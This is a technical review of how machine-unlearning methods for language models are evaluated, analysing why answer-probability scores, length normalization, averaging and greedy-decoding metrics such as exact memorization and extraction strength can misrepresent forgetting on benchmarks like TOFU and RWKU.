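# Answer-token likelihood as a measure of forgetting in language model unlearning

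## How the probability of a reference answer is used to score forgetting

Machine unlearning is the removal of chosen training data's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Early research dealt with image classifiers, but much of it now deals with large language models, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. These models learn from web text that contains private details, copyrighted books and hazardous instructions, and they can reproduce parts of it. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing et al., 2025) includes among the legal reasons for unlearning Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, which lets people request the erasure of their personal data. Retraining without the data would satisfy such a request, but it is far too expensive to do for every request.

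A common way to check whether unlearning worked is to ask the model a question about the removed data and compute the probability it still assigns to the answer as worded in the training text. Researchers interpret a large drop in this probability as forgetting. That interpretation may not be right, because a fact can be worded in many ways and the check covers only one of them.

### Unlearning and the model it aims at

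The forget set contains the question-answer pairs or texts whose influence must be removed. The retain set is the training data that should stay, or a sample of it. The standard for comparison is a retain model, which is trained in the same way but never on the forget set. Ren and colleagues define unlearning as finding a model whose output distribution is as close as possible to the retain model's. *GRACE* (Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) calls the retain model the "gold model".

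Most methods train the original model a little further with an altered loss (the number that training minimizes). Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to make the forget-set answers less probable. It is unstable and ruins the model if continued too long. Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds a term for ordinary training on the retain set to preserve the model's other behavior. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced the method of the same name (NPO) as a drop-in replacement intended to fix gradient ascent. NPO adapts its loss from methods that train chatbots on pairs of better and worse responses. It uses only the worse response, which is the forget-set answer, and pushes its probability down less strongly as the answer becomes less probable. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead steers the internal activations that forget-set text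 produces towards random vectors.

### From token probabilities to one number

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, and these probabilities sum to one. To generate text, a program picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

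Scoring a reference answer, a fixed string chosen by the evaluator, does not require the model to generate text. The evaluator joins the question and the reference answer into a single sequence and passes it through the model once. The model outputs a probability distribution for the next token at each position, and the evaluator looks up the probability of each token in the reference answer, ignoring those in the question. This procedure is called teacher forcing. The probability of the third answer token, for example, is computed with the correct second token in place, even if the model would have generated a different one.

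Take an invented answer of four tokens.

| Token | Probability given the correct tokens before it | Log-loss (minus the natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

Multiplying the probabilities gives the string probability, P(a|q), where q is the question and a the answer:

P(a|q) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.342

This is the chance of getting exactly that answer text when the program samples from the model's distribution unaltered (at "temperature 1"), so here about one time in three. Averaging the last column gives the mean log-loss, 0.268, the quantity that language models minimize in training. Raising the string probability to the power 1/|a|, where |a| is the number of tokens, gives the normalized answer probability:

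P(a|q)^(1/|a|) = 0.342^(1/4) = 0.765

which is the geometric mean of the four token probabilities. These are three expressions of one measurement. With S for the normalized answer probability, L for the mean log-loss and n for the number of tokens:

S = exp(−L), L = −ln S, P(a|q) = S^n = exp(−nL)

Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is 1/S, or 1.31 in the example. Recovering the string probability from S requires the answer's length in tokens, because a score of 0.765 means a probability of 0.342 for four tokens but about 0.005 for twenty. Papers on unlearning mostly report S, averaged over all the questions in the forget set.

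### TOFU and the papers after it

The score in this form comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark designed to control exactly where a model had seen each fact. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with attributes such as birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions fixed in advance, and write 20 question-answer pairs about each, 4,000 in all. Since the authors do not exist, a model can know about them only from the benchmark's fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset). Llama-2-7B did learn the facts during fine-tuning, which raised the overlap between its generated answers and the reference answers from 0.36 to 0.98.

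The benchmark then sets three tasks, in which the model must forget 1, 5 or 10% of the data (2, 10 or 20 authors) and keep the rest. The retain model takes little compute to train here, because only the fine-tuning stage has to be repeated on the remaining authors. Maini and colleagues compute P(a|q)^(1/|a|) as above for the forget set and the retain set. For two further sets of questions, on real authors and world facts, they divide the probability of the right answer by the sum of the probabilities of all the answer options.

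TOFU plotted the forget-set score over the course of unlearning, with lower values being better, but did not use it as the final measure of forgetting and left it out of both of the benchmark's headline numbers. Later researchers gave the score a larger role. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, and TOFU's probability metric spread along with the benchmark.

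Papers still regularly use the score in 2026. *Confess What You Know* (2026) reports it on TOFU, treating a lower probability on the forget set as better forgetting, and *EvoMU* (2026) also marks lower values as better. *Replay What Matters* (2026) applies the same formula to the forget and retain sets. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal et al., 2026) extends it to RWKU, a benchmark about real, well-known people who appeared in the model's original training data.

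Other papers combine the reference answer's probability with other measures. *GROM* (2026) subtracts probability, text overlap and extraction strength each from one, then combines the results into a "forget efficacy" score. Extraction strength measures how much of the answer an evaluator must supply before the model completes the rest. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) averages probability and overlap on the forget set, then divides the model's performance on everything else by that average.

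### Why researchers choose it

Scoring a reference answer takes less computation than generating a new one. The model can score a whole answer in one pass, whereas generation takes a step for every token. This saving matters because the largest TOFU forget set has 400 questions to evaluate at every checkpoint. The score also has no sampling noise, so the same weights and string give the same number, up to rounding in the hardware. The evaluator doesn't need a human or machine judge to decide whether "historical novels" is close enough to "Historical Fiction".

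The value is also continuous, so it can reveal knowledge that no longer appears in the generated text. For this reason, Maini and colleagues report it alongside ROUGE-L recall, the overlap measure mentioned above. This is the share of the reference answer that reappears in the same order in the generated answer. A model may start to answer wrongly under greedy decoding (always taking the most probable next token) while the probability it assigns to the reference answer stays the same. They call this an "illusion of forgetting".

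Belieni and colleagues' results on RWKU contain a clear case. They asked a Llama model of 3 billion parameters to forget twenty people in five batches of four. After the first batch, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, had cut the overlap from 0.78 to 0.27. The average normalized answer probability had gone only from 0.34 to 0.29. Anyone looking at the generated answers alone would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. (The experiment used a single random seed, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

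The four-token example shows how such a gap can arise. If the first token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while a rival token's rises to 0.5, greedy decoding picks the rival and may never return to the reference answer. With teacher forcing, the model is still given the correct first token, the other three are as probable as before, and the score drops only from 0.765 to 0.624. The opposite gap also occurs, where the probability falls but the output stays the same, as Maini and colleagues noted too.

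### The value a forgetting model should reach

If the retain model is the standard, the right score is the retain model's score, which is not zero. One TOFU question asks in which genre Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes, and the reference answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." The question already contains nearly all of this sentence. A model that never saw this author, but learned the format from 180 others, should easily predict the name and the stock phrase, and it has some chance of guessing the genre.

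In the invented example, suppose that only the fourth token carries the fact, and that the retain model gives it a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.5. The retain model's normalized answer probability is then 0.43. An unlearning method that lowers the score to 0.02 has gone well below this target and has also damaged something other than the fact.

Measurements of overlap on TOFU are consistent with this. In *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran retain models on the forget set of the 1% task and found ROUGE-L scores of 0.41 for Llama-2-7B, 0.42 for OPT-2.7B and 0.43 for Phi-1.5. Models that had trained on the forget-set authors scored 0.99, 0.75 and 0.96. A model with no knowledge of these authors therefore still reproduces about two fifths of the wording of the reference answers. ROUGE-L values can't be read as probabilities, but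 answer words that are predictable from the question should raise both measures.

Their results also show that a lower overlap can be further from the retain model's. On Llama-2-7B, training towards answers such as "I don't know" reduced the overlap to 0.18, far below the retain model's 0.41, and a statistical comparison still found a difference between the two models (p = 0.003). Pang and colleagues state that a score nearer the retain model's is better, but the column in their results table has a downward arrow, which usually means that lower is better.

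The target probability cannot be a published constant, because it depends on the base model and the split. Maini and colleagues point out that it also depends on chance, since two retain models that differ only in their random seed may assign different probabilities to the forget set, though neither was trained on any of it. For this reason, they judge forgetting by the truth ratio instead of raw probability. The truth ratio divides the average normalized probability of five false answers by that of a reworded true answer. Their "forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test comparing the distributions of truth ratios from the unlearned model and the retain model. A high p-value means that the test cannot distinguish the two distributions.

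An evaluator who prefers the plain score can still measure the target by running the retain model on the same strings, ideally with several seeds. This takes little effort on TOFU because retain models are already available. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) combines nine unlearning algorithms and sixteen evaluation metrics in one code library, released with more than 450 model checkpoints. Belieni and colleagues took their TOFU retain models from that source.

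For real people, this comparison is usually impossible because repeating the original training without them is too expensive. In *OPT-OUT*, Choi, Rim and colleagues (2024) tried to make models forget 20 of the most viewed people on Wikipedia, and they say they could not use TOFU's test for this reason. Their own forget quality is a harmonic mean of probability, overlap and truth ratio on the forget set, scaled so that higher is better. The original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 45.5. NPO without any retain data scored 89.7, above the 87.8 of their proposed method. But the same NPO model scored 0.0 on their retain quality, a harmonic mean of six values that can fall to almost zero if just one of them is near zero. Its average over eight general benchmarks also fell from 64.7 to 37.5.

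RWKU reports a similar result. After the fourth batch, gradient ascent had a forget probability of 0.00 and a general utility of 0.004, compared with 0.497 for the original model. That forget probability would be a perfect score if lower were always better, but a broken model gives low probability to most sentences, including the one being tested.

Combined scores have the same problem. Under *GROM*'s rule, a retain model with an overlap of 0.41 would score 0.59 out of 1 for that component, and a model that produced gibberish would score higher. The ratio in *Erasing Without Remembering* also keeps growing as the forget-set probability falls below the retain model's. Its numerator offers some protection because it falls if the model's other capabilities degrade, but the formula doesn't specify a stopping point.

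### When training and scoring use the same quantity

A more basic reason for caution about low scores is that gradient ascent optimizes for them directly. In TOFU, the fine-tuning loss for one question is the mean log-loss over the answer tokens, which equals −ln S. Gradient ascent maximizes the average of this loss over the forget set, so it minimizes the average logarithm of the score on the same strings that the evaluator later uses. Reporting the score afterwards is therefore close to reporting the final training loss in other units. A low score confirms that the optimization worked, which is worth knowing, but it is little evidence about any string outside the training data.

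NPO differs in how hard it pushes. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, set out its gradient as the gradient-ascent direction multiplied by a weight:

w = 2P^β / (P^β + P₀^β)

Here P is the current string probability of the forget-set answer, P₀ is its value before unlearning, and the researcher chooses β. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as P drops below P₀. With β = 0.1, it has fallen to about 0.18 by the time a twenty-token answer has become ten billion times less probable, which leaves the normalized score at roughly a third of its initial value. NPO thus lowers the same quantity as gradient ascent, but less strongly as that quantity falls. Fan and colleagues object that NPO measures progress from the original model, so it can keep lowering the probability of answers that the model had only weakly memorized and that needed little further unlearning.

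Their replacement, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and uses the average log-probability of the answer tokens, as the formula in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) shows. That average is ln S, so the training loss contains the logarithm of the evaluation metric.

On RWKU, SimNPO had the highest score after the first batch, the 0.29 mentioned earlier, while gradient ascent (run with a retain term, so in effect GradDiff) fell from 0.34 to 0.00. Much of this difference arises because SimNPO's loss gives little weight to answers whose score S is already low. Without its optional margin, the loss weights the gradient of ln S by 2S^β/(1 + S^β). Belieni and colleagues tried β between 2.5 and 4.5, so an answer that starts at the RWKU average of 0.34 has an initial weight between 0.02 and 0.13. They also multiplied the whole forget term by 0.125.

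Gradient ascent had a forget probability of 0.00 and SimNPO had 0.29, which would rank gradient ascent far ahead. But their generated answers had similar overlap with the reference answers, 0.34 for gradient ascent and 0.27 for SimNPO, and by that measure SimNPO had forgotten slightly more. Much of the gap in forget probability reflects how steeply each loss slopes at low probabilities, so the gap is weak evidence about which model kept more of the facts.

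The training objective overlaps less with the score in methods that train on something other than the reference answer's probability. RMU's forgetting term acts on activations, so a fall in answer probability is a consequence of the training, not its stated aim. Plain refusal training only makes replies such as "I don't know" more probable. This still lowers the score somewhat, because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one and making refusals more probable makes other answers less probable overall. Belieni and colleagues also describe a preference-based variant that treats the refusal as the better response and the original answer as the worse one, which penalizes the reference answer directly, much as NPO does.

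## What length normalization and averaging do to the score

Published forgetting scores are usually averaged twice, over the tokens in each answer and over all the answers in the forget set. Each average discards information.

### Why evaluators normalize for length

String probability falls with every added token, because each token multiplies it by a number below one. If a model gives every token of an answer a probability of 0.95, the string probability is 0.60 for ten tokens and 0.13 for forty. The longer answer looks much closer to forgotten, even though the model predicts each token equally well in both.

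Taking the n-th root removes this effect. In *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove all of a model's knowledge about one author, and they normalize to compare long and short answers fairly. The convention is also common outside unlearning. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares models' stated confidence with the confidence in their token probabilities, and uses the geometric mean so that the result does not depend on the answer's length.

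Length normalization makes the average predictability per token comparable across answers of different lengths. Assessing the risk of a leak requires the probability that the model outputs the whole text, which still depends on length. A normalized score of 0.9 corresponds to a string probability of 0.59 for five tokens and 0.005 for fifty. Conversely, a string probability of 0.01 gives a normalized score of 0.40 for five tokens and 0.91 for fifty.

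Ma and colleagues trained a Llama-2 model to prefer refusals over the original answers, which lowered the mean score on the forgotten authors from 0.99 to 0.35. For an answer of twenty tokens, a score of 0.35 means a string probability below one in a billion, so sampling would practically never produce that answer, although the paper describes the original answers as still having a high generation probability. Its conclusion that the method made refusals more likely without removing the facts may still be right. Better evidence for it than the 0.35 is that, given six options, the model ranked a rewording of the true answer first in 52% of cases, compared with 66% before unlearning and 17% for random guessing.

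### One fact among many tokens

In a hypothetical answer of twenty tokens, each token has a probability of 0.98 before unlearning. One token states the fact, and the other nineteen are wording. One unlearning method suppresses only the fact token, while another suppresses only the first four words.

| Model | Fact token | Wording tokens | Normalized score | String probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
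| Before unlearning | 0.98 | all at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Fact suppressed | 0.001 | all at 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.0007 |
| Opening suppressed | 0.98 | four at 0.01, fifteen at 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.000000007 |

The second model no longer supplies the fact in this sentence, while the third supplies it almost with certainty once the opening is in place. An evaluator who prefers low scores would still conclude that the third model forgot more.

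This wrong ranking occurs because log-loss sums over the tokens with equal weight, regardless of how much each contributes to the meaning. Normalization does not cause it, since the string probability ranks the two models in the same order, as it must for answers of equal length. Normalization only reduces the effect of a single token on the score. If one token's probability changes by a factor r, the score for an answer of n tokens changes by a factor r^(1/n).

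Because of that exponent, losing the same fact gives different scores at different answer lengths. If the fact token's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.001 and the other tokens' probabilities don't change, the score is 0.25 for a five-token answer, 0.69 for twenty tokens and 0.85 for fifty. The normalized score is therefore independent of length only when the probabilities are spread evenly across the tokens, but facts are often concentrated in a few tokens.

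Second, a very low score on a long answer is very unlikely to come from suppressing the fact alone. For the twenty-token answer to score 0.10 with the probabilities of the other tokens unchanged, the fact token's probability would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰. A method with a forget-set probability of 0.00 on full-sentence answers has almost certainly suppressed a lot of ordinary wording too.

*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) lists a plain average of the token probabilities as another common confidence score. This average is even less sensitive to the loss of the fact. It is 0.93 for the model that lost the fact and 0.79 for the one that lost the opening.

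Overlap measures have the same weakness. In *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about who wrote the Harry Potter books, where the reference answer is a full sentence. A reply that repeats the sentence but names the wrong person shares eight words with the reference, so it gets a higher ROUGE-L score than a short reply that correctly names J.K. Rowling but shares fewer words. Dorna and colleagues warn that TOFU's wordy answers invite this problem, because the overlap may reflect a sentence template. They contrast TOFU with MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books, whose knowledge questions typically have single-word answers. Such answers contain little besides the fact being tested, so one remedy is to write test questions that have short answers.

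### Tokenization

The length n counts tokens, and different model families split the same text differently. Suppose two models each assign a sentence a probability of 10⁻²⁰, but one tokenizer splits it into 50 tokens and the other into 40. The scores are 0.40 and 0.32. An evaluator comparing a Llama model with a Phi model would see a gap caused by tokenization rather than memory. Comparing each model with a retain model from the same family avoids the problem.

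How the fact itself is tokenized also affects the score. A rare surname may take three or four tokens, and the later ones are often easy to predict because teacher forcing gives the model the first.

TOFU contains an example in which even whole words behave this way. One reference answer states that the father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer, and Miao and colleagues show that the Llama-2 and Phi-1.5 tokenizers both split the profession into "civil" and "engineer". A model with no information about the father's job would still give "engineer" a high probability after "civil". If "civil" has probability 0.001 and "engineer" has 0.98, their geometric mean is about 0.03, which is about thirty times the probability of "civil", the token that tests the knowledge.

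### Averaging over the forget set

Evaluators usually take the plain mean of the answers' scores, but they can also average the log-losses first and convert the result back into a probability, which gives the geometric mean of the scores. Both conventions are in use for related quantities. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) combines the scores of several reworded answers by their geometric mean. *RESTOR* (2024), which tests whether unlearning can restore knowledge that earlier training corrupted, reports the logarithm of the normalized probability, and the mean of these logarithms is the logarithm of the geometric mean. Evaluators can also pool all the tokens in the forget set, which gives long answers more weight.

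The choice of averaging method can change the result a great deal. Suppose a forget set has two answers, a five-token answer with a mean log-loss of 3 and a fifty-token answer with a mean log-loss of 0.1. Averaging their two scores gives 0.48. Averaging their mean losses and converting the result to a probability gives 0.21, while doing the same with the mean loss over all 55 tokens gives 0.70. If a paper reports only "probability on the forget set", readers can't tell which method it used.

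Averages also hide answers that unlearning did not affect. Suppose that, on TOFU's task of forgetting twenty authors, a method lowers the scores for nineteen to 0.02 and leaves the twentieth at 0.95. The plain mean is 0.067 and the geometric mean is 0.024, so both look like successful forgetting, or over-forgetting if the retain model scores higher. In practice, the twentieth author could be the person who requested erasure.

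The plain and geometric means fail differently when a method suppresses only a few answers. If it lowers the answer probability to one in a million for two authors and leaves it at 0.95 for the other eighteen, the plain mean is 0.86, which correctly suggests that most of the knowledge is intact. The geometric mean is 0.24 because log-loss has no upper limit, so a few extreme values can dominate the average. Gradient ascent can therefore make progress on its objective by making already improbable answers even less likely. The plain mean is safer for reporting, though it still doesn't show which answers remain likely.

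Publishing the individual values would solve this, and it costs almost nothing. The sample metric code that Dorna and colleagues print returns the result for every question along with the mean. (The sample computes ROUGE, but the same design would work for probability.)

Fan and colleagues split the forget set of TOFU's 5% task in half, fine-tuned a model on the retain set and the first half only, and then applied unlearning to both halves. After NPO, forget quality (TOFU's p-value) was 0.47 on the half the model had never been trained on and 0.00 on the half it had memorized. A single figure for the whole forget set would have hidden NPO's failure on the answers that needed unlearning. SimNPO reached 0.70 on both halves.

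### How certain a fine-tuned model is of each token

The invented example gave every token a starting probability of 0.98, which measurements suggest is realistic for TOFU. Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, fine-tuned LLaDA-8B on TOFU and recorded the probability of the correct token at 7,211 positions in forget-set answers. The mean was 0.96, and the probability was above 0.9 at 92.2% of positions and above 0.99 at 77.2%.

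LLaDA is a masked diffusion model, which generates text by filling in blanks in any order. It can use the words on both sides of a blank, whereas the models discussed so far use only the preceding words. Filling a gap in a mostly visible sentence is easier, so these percentages don't apply directly to those models. They can't be converted into an answer score either, since the paper's separate answer-probability metric gives the fine-tuned LLaDA only 0.337 on the forget set.

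For an ordinary left-to-right model, the mean score of 0.9908 that Ma and colleagues found before unlearning supports a similar conclusion. A twenty-token answer with that score has a string probability of 0.83. No token in that answer can have a probability below 0.83, because a product of probabilities can't exceed its smallest factor.

Garber and Tirer also tracked token probabilities during unlearning, with a method that trains the model to match its own original predictions made without seeing the question. After nine epochs the mean probability had fallen to 0.55. The drop was uneven, with 35.5% of positions still above 0.9 and the rest averaging a probability of about a third. A second version of the loss, which measures the difference between the two distributions in the other direction, left 8.5% of positions above 0.9.

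They attribute the difference to the first loss having almost no gradient where the model is nearly certain, so training stalls on the best-memorized tokens. They interpret the surviving positions as residual knowledge, but some are probably plain wording that any competent model would fill in correctly. Their count doesn't separate wording from facts, so 35.5% is best taken as an upper limit on what the method missed.

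Gradient ascent has a milder form of the same problem. It lowers a token's output score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so a token at 0.99 is pushed down a tenth as hard as a token at 0.90. Unlearning therefore starts at tokens where the model already gave some probability to alternatives. In a full-sentence answer, these may well be in the opening, which could have been phrased in several ways. The third model in the table above is a plausible result of this kind of training, although the arithmetic doesn't show how common it is.

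### Scoring only the tokens that carry the fact

One repair is to give the important tokens more weight. *Probability is Not Enough* describes a general form of this, drawn from research on model uncertainty, which raises each token's probability to its own weight before multiplying. If the fact token in the twenty-token example gets half the total weight, the model that lost the fact scores 0.03 and the one that lost its opening scores 0.60, which is the right order.

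For unlearning, Miao and colleagues go further with a metric called Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation (DCUE), which keeps only the "core tokens", the smallest set that determines whether the question has been answered. GPT-4o-mini selects them by rewriting the answer as a fill-in-the-blank question and then filling in the blank. The evaluator then looks up the probabilities of those words under teacher forcing. In a manual check of 200 forget-set items, 97% of the selections were correct. Three other language models were correct on 94% to 98.5%.

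The second part of DCUE replaces the retain model with the original open model, from before any fine-tuning on the private data. The evaluator collects the core-token probabilities that this model and the unlearned model give on the forget set, and computes the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between them, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Part of that gap exists only because the unlearned model was fine-tuned on the retain set. To estimate this part, the evaluator measures the same distance on a validation set of similar questions that were in neither model's fine-tuning data, and subtracts it:

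corrected distance = max(distance on forget set − distance on validation set, 0)

The result becomes a p-value, which evaluators interpret the same way as TOFU's forget quality. Miao and colleagues compared these p-values with those from a true retain model, using 100 random validation sets. They found one outlier in 200 comparisons for Phi-1.5 and none for Llama-2.

DCUE gave the retain model a perfect score and the model before unlearning the worst possible score. The retain model's score also didn't change after further fine-tuning or after unlearning of other data, whereas TOFU's forget quality was much less stable. But these tests cover only the two extremes, and dilution matters for models in between. When Miao and colleagues scored all tokens instead of the core ones, DCUE separated the extremes just as well, but on Phi-1.5 its stability after further fine-tuning dropped from 1.0 to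 0.84. The added stability is a benefit of using core tokens, but it isn't evidence that they detect forgetting more accurately, so the case for them still rests mostly on the arithmetic of dilution.

They also applied DCUE to six unlearning methods and concluded that none had truly removed the knowledge. For Llama-2 with a forget set of 10% of the data, the p-value was 1.0 × 10⁻³³ before unlearning and 1.4 × 10⁻³⁰ after SimNPO, the best method. The retain model had a p-value of 1.0. SimNPO raised the p-value more than a thousandfold, but the test's formula implies that the underlying distance shrank by only about 5%.

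The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance ignores direction, so a model can fail the test either because it still knows the answers or because it pushes the core tokens far below the original model's level. These numbers could therefore reflect overshooting, which gradient ascent is known for, rather than remaining knowledge. The p-values alone don't distinguish the two failures, and a plot of the core-token probabilities would have been more informative.

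Selecting core tokens also has drawbacks. Someone has to decide what the fact is, which is easy for a profession but hard for a question such as how a father's work influenced his daughter's books. The selection depends on a second language model, and using a commercial one may mean sending private data to an outside company to check that the data has been forgotten. The likelihood of the core tokens also still depends on one particular sentence, because the evaluator supplies the correct wording before them. The approach makes little sense for copyrighted text, because the wording itself has to be unlearned.

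### Length normalization in SimNPO's loss

Answer length also causes problems in training. NPO uses the unnormalized string probability, and the gradient of its logarithm is n times the gradient of ln S. At the same weight, NPO therefore pushes the normalized score of a forty-token answer four times as hard as that of a ten-token answer. Fan and colleagues derive that the number of steps NPO needs to bring S below a given level is roughly proportional to 1/n, under simplifying assumptions that include ln S changing linearly with the model's parameters. Training therefore either stops before short answers reach that level or pushes long answers too far below it.

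SimNPO divides the log-probability by the answer's length, n, as does *SimPO* (2024), the method for training models on human preferences that inspired it. In *SimPO*, the division addresses a related bias. Summed log-probabilities tend to be lower for longer sequences, and training without the division led to longer but worse responses. In SimNPO, the division adds a factor of 1/n to the gradient for each answer, and the number of steps no longer depends on length.

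Part of the evidence for NPO's length bias is weak. On TOFU's 5% task, Fan and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half. Both are p-values far above any usual threshold, so the test could not distinguish NPO from the retain model in either half.

Their ablation is more convincing because it isolates the length factor. When β, which controls how quickly the push fades, goes to zero, NPO becomes GradDiff and SimNPO becomes GradDiff with each answer weighted by 1/n. The weighted version had clearly better forget quality. A test with a small GPT-2 trained on artificial sequences also favored SimNPO. To forget sequences of length 5 as thoroughly as a retrained model, NPO did more damage to the retained data than SimNPO did.

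SimNPO also drops the comparison with the original model, and researchers disagree about the effect. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) argues that nothing then limits how far the model drifts, and reports a sharp loss of general ability even with a retain term. But on TOFU's 10% task, Fan and colleagues found that SimNPO kept model utility at 0.62, the same as before unlearning, while NPO lowered it to 0.55. A method can normalize by length and still keep the comparison. The SimNPO formula that Miao and colleagues print contains the original model, so if they ran it as printed, their best-scoring method was a length-normalized NPO.

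Neither version addresses dilution. Dividing by n balances long answers against short ones, but every token's log-probability still has the same weight within an answer. If only one token in a twenty-token answer states the fact, 95% of the weight falls on the wording around it.

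## Decoding tests: answers that stay top-ranked or return under sampling

A decoding rule turns a language model's probabilities into the text users see. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, so its output depends on which token ranks first, not on how probable that token is.

Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of every token in a ten-token answer from 0.98 to 0.30, and the next most likely token at each position has a probability of 0.10. The normalized score falls from 0.98 to 0.30, and the string probability falls from 0.82 to 0.000006. Greedy decoding still produces the answer word for word, because the correct token is still the most likely one at all ten positions.

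Common unlearning losses allow this outcome. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) points out that gradient ascent and NPO specify only what should become less likely. Training can satisfy them by moving the probability to a few alternatives, spreading it over many, or degrading the model's predictions in general. In the example, training spread the probability thinly, so no alternative became top-ranked. If a single alternative had received all of the lost 0.68 at any position, the output would have changed there.

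### What the score implies about greedy output

Greedy decoding reproduces the reference answer exactly if every token in it is the model's top prediction given the correct tokens before it. A token with a probability above 0.5 must be the top prediction, because less than 0.5 is left for all the others together. The string probability can't exceed its smallest factor, so a string probability above 0.5 means that every token is above 0.5. For the normalized score S of an answer with n tokens, this gives a sufficient condition:

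S > 0.5^(1/n) ⇒ greedy decoding prints the reference answer

The threshold is 0.871 for five tokens, 0.966 for twenty and 0.986 for fifty. It can't be any lower, as a twenty-token answer shows. If nineteen of its tokens have a probability near 1 and the last has 0.49 while a competing token has 0.51, the score is 0.965, but greedy decoding picks the competing token.

With a vocabulary of V tokens, the top prediction always has a probability of at least 1/V, since the V probabilities sum to one. An answer that greedy decoding reproduces therefore has a score of at least 1/V, and a lower score rules out exact reproduction. For Llama-2, which has 32,000 tokens, this limit is about 0.00003. Working models rarely spread their predictions so evenly, so an evaluator could defend a higher limit, but only by measuring how probable top predictions usually are, which the score alone doesn't show.

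Between the two limits, the score does not determine whether greedy decoding prints the answer. Most of the forget-set scores quoted so far for unlearned models lie in this range, including the 0.35 after refusal training on TOFU and SimNPO's 0.29 on RWKU. The 0.99 for TOFU answers before unlearning is above the upper limit for any answer of up to 68 tokens. (These figures are averages, and the limits hold only for individual answers.)

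### Counting top predictions instead

Two metrics measure rank directly. Exact memorization is the share of answer tokens that are the model's top prediction under teacher forcing. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* traces it to a 2022 paper by Tirumala and colleagues. Extraction strength, which goes back to Carlini and colleagues in 2021, is 1 − k/n, where n is the number of tokens in the answer and k is the smallest number of opening tokens the evaluator must supply for greedy decoding to complete the rest exactly. If the evaluator must supply the whole answer, k equals n and the extraction strength is zero.

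Take an invented answer of eight tokens, "Her father worked as a civil engineer", with the full stop as the eighth.

| Tokens that are no longer the top prediction | Exact memorization | Extraction strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| "worked" | 0.875 | 0.625 |
| "civil" | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| The full stop | 0.875 | 0 |
| "worked" and "civil" | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Both metrics use the same list of hits and misses. Exact memorization depends on the number of misses, while k is the position of the last miss, because greedy decoding completes everything after that point. Extraction strength therefore cannot exceed exact memorization. In the ten-token example both are 1, although the normalized score is 0.30. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) makes the general point that perplexity-style metrics reward a method that lowers an answer's probability without changing the tokens greedy decoding picks,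 while extraction strength penalizes it.

The table also shows how each metric can mislead. Exact memorization is the same for a model that lost the profession and one that lost only the full stop. Extraction strength is lower for the model that lost the full stop, even though its greedy output still names the profession. *Learning What to Forget* acknowledges this brittleness, which comes from requiring an exact match through the end of the answer.

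Extraction likelihood, which Jang and colleagues introduced in 2023 and *UNDIAL* (2024) describes, relaxes that demand. The evaluator lets the model continue from many points in the text and measures what share of the short word sequences in each continuation also occurs in the true remainder. This takes a lot of compute because every starting point needs a new generation, so *UNDIAL* starts only at every fortieth token of its 200-token passages.

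### What the two metrics find after unlearning

Belieni and colleagues measured both metrics on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. After NPO removed the first two authors in TOFU, exact memorization fell from 0.98 to 0.67 and extraction strength fell from 0.81 to 0.09. If each score were the share of knowledge left, the model would have kept two thirds of it according to exact memorization but almost none according to extraction strength.

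Neither conclusion follows, because many answer tokens are easy to predict without the fact. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives an example with a nine-token answer. After unlearning, the model no longer predicts "florist", "game" and "developer", the words that name two professions, but it still predicts the other six tokens, so its exact memorization is 0.67. The paper compares exact memorization with a guessing baseline, which is how often the model's prediction matches a token drawn at random from the forget set. A retain model would be a stricter baseline, because it has also learned which words usually follow which.

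Probability and rank also diverge in the opposite direction from the ten-token example. After models unlearned the first batch of people in RWKU, the average normalized answer probability was 0.00 for gradient ascent and 0.03 for NPO. Exact memorization fell only from 0.70 to 0.36 and 0.39, respectively, so the models still ranked more than half as many tokens first as before. This can happen because normalized probability is a geometric mean, which a few very unlikely tokens can pull close to zero. If two of five tokens have a probability of 0.9 and the other three have one in a million, the score is about 0.0002 and exact memorization is 0.4. RWKU answers are only a few words long, so some of the tokens still ranked first may be later pieces of a name whose first piece the evaluator has supplied, which would make them weak evidence that the model retains the fact.

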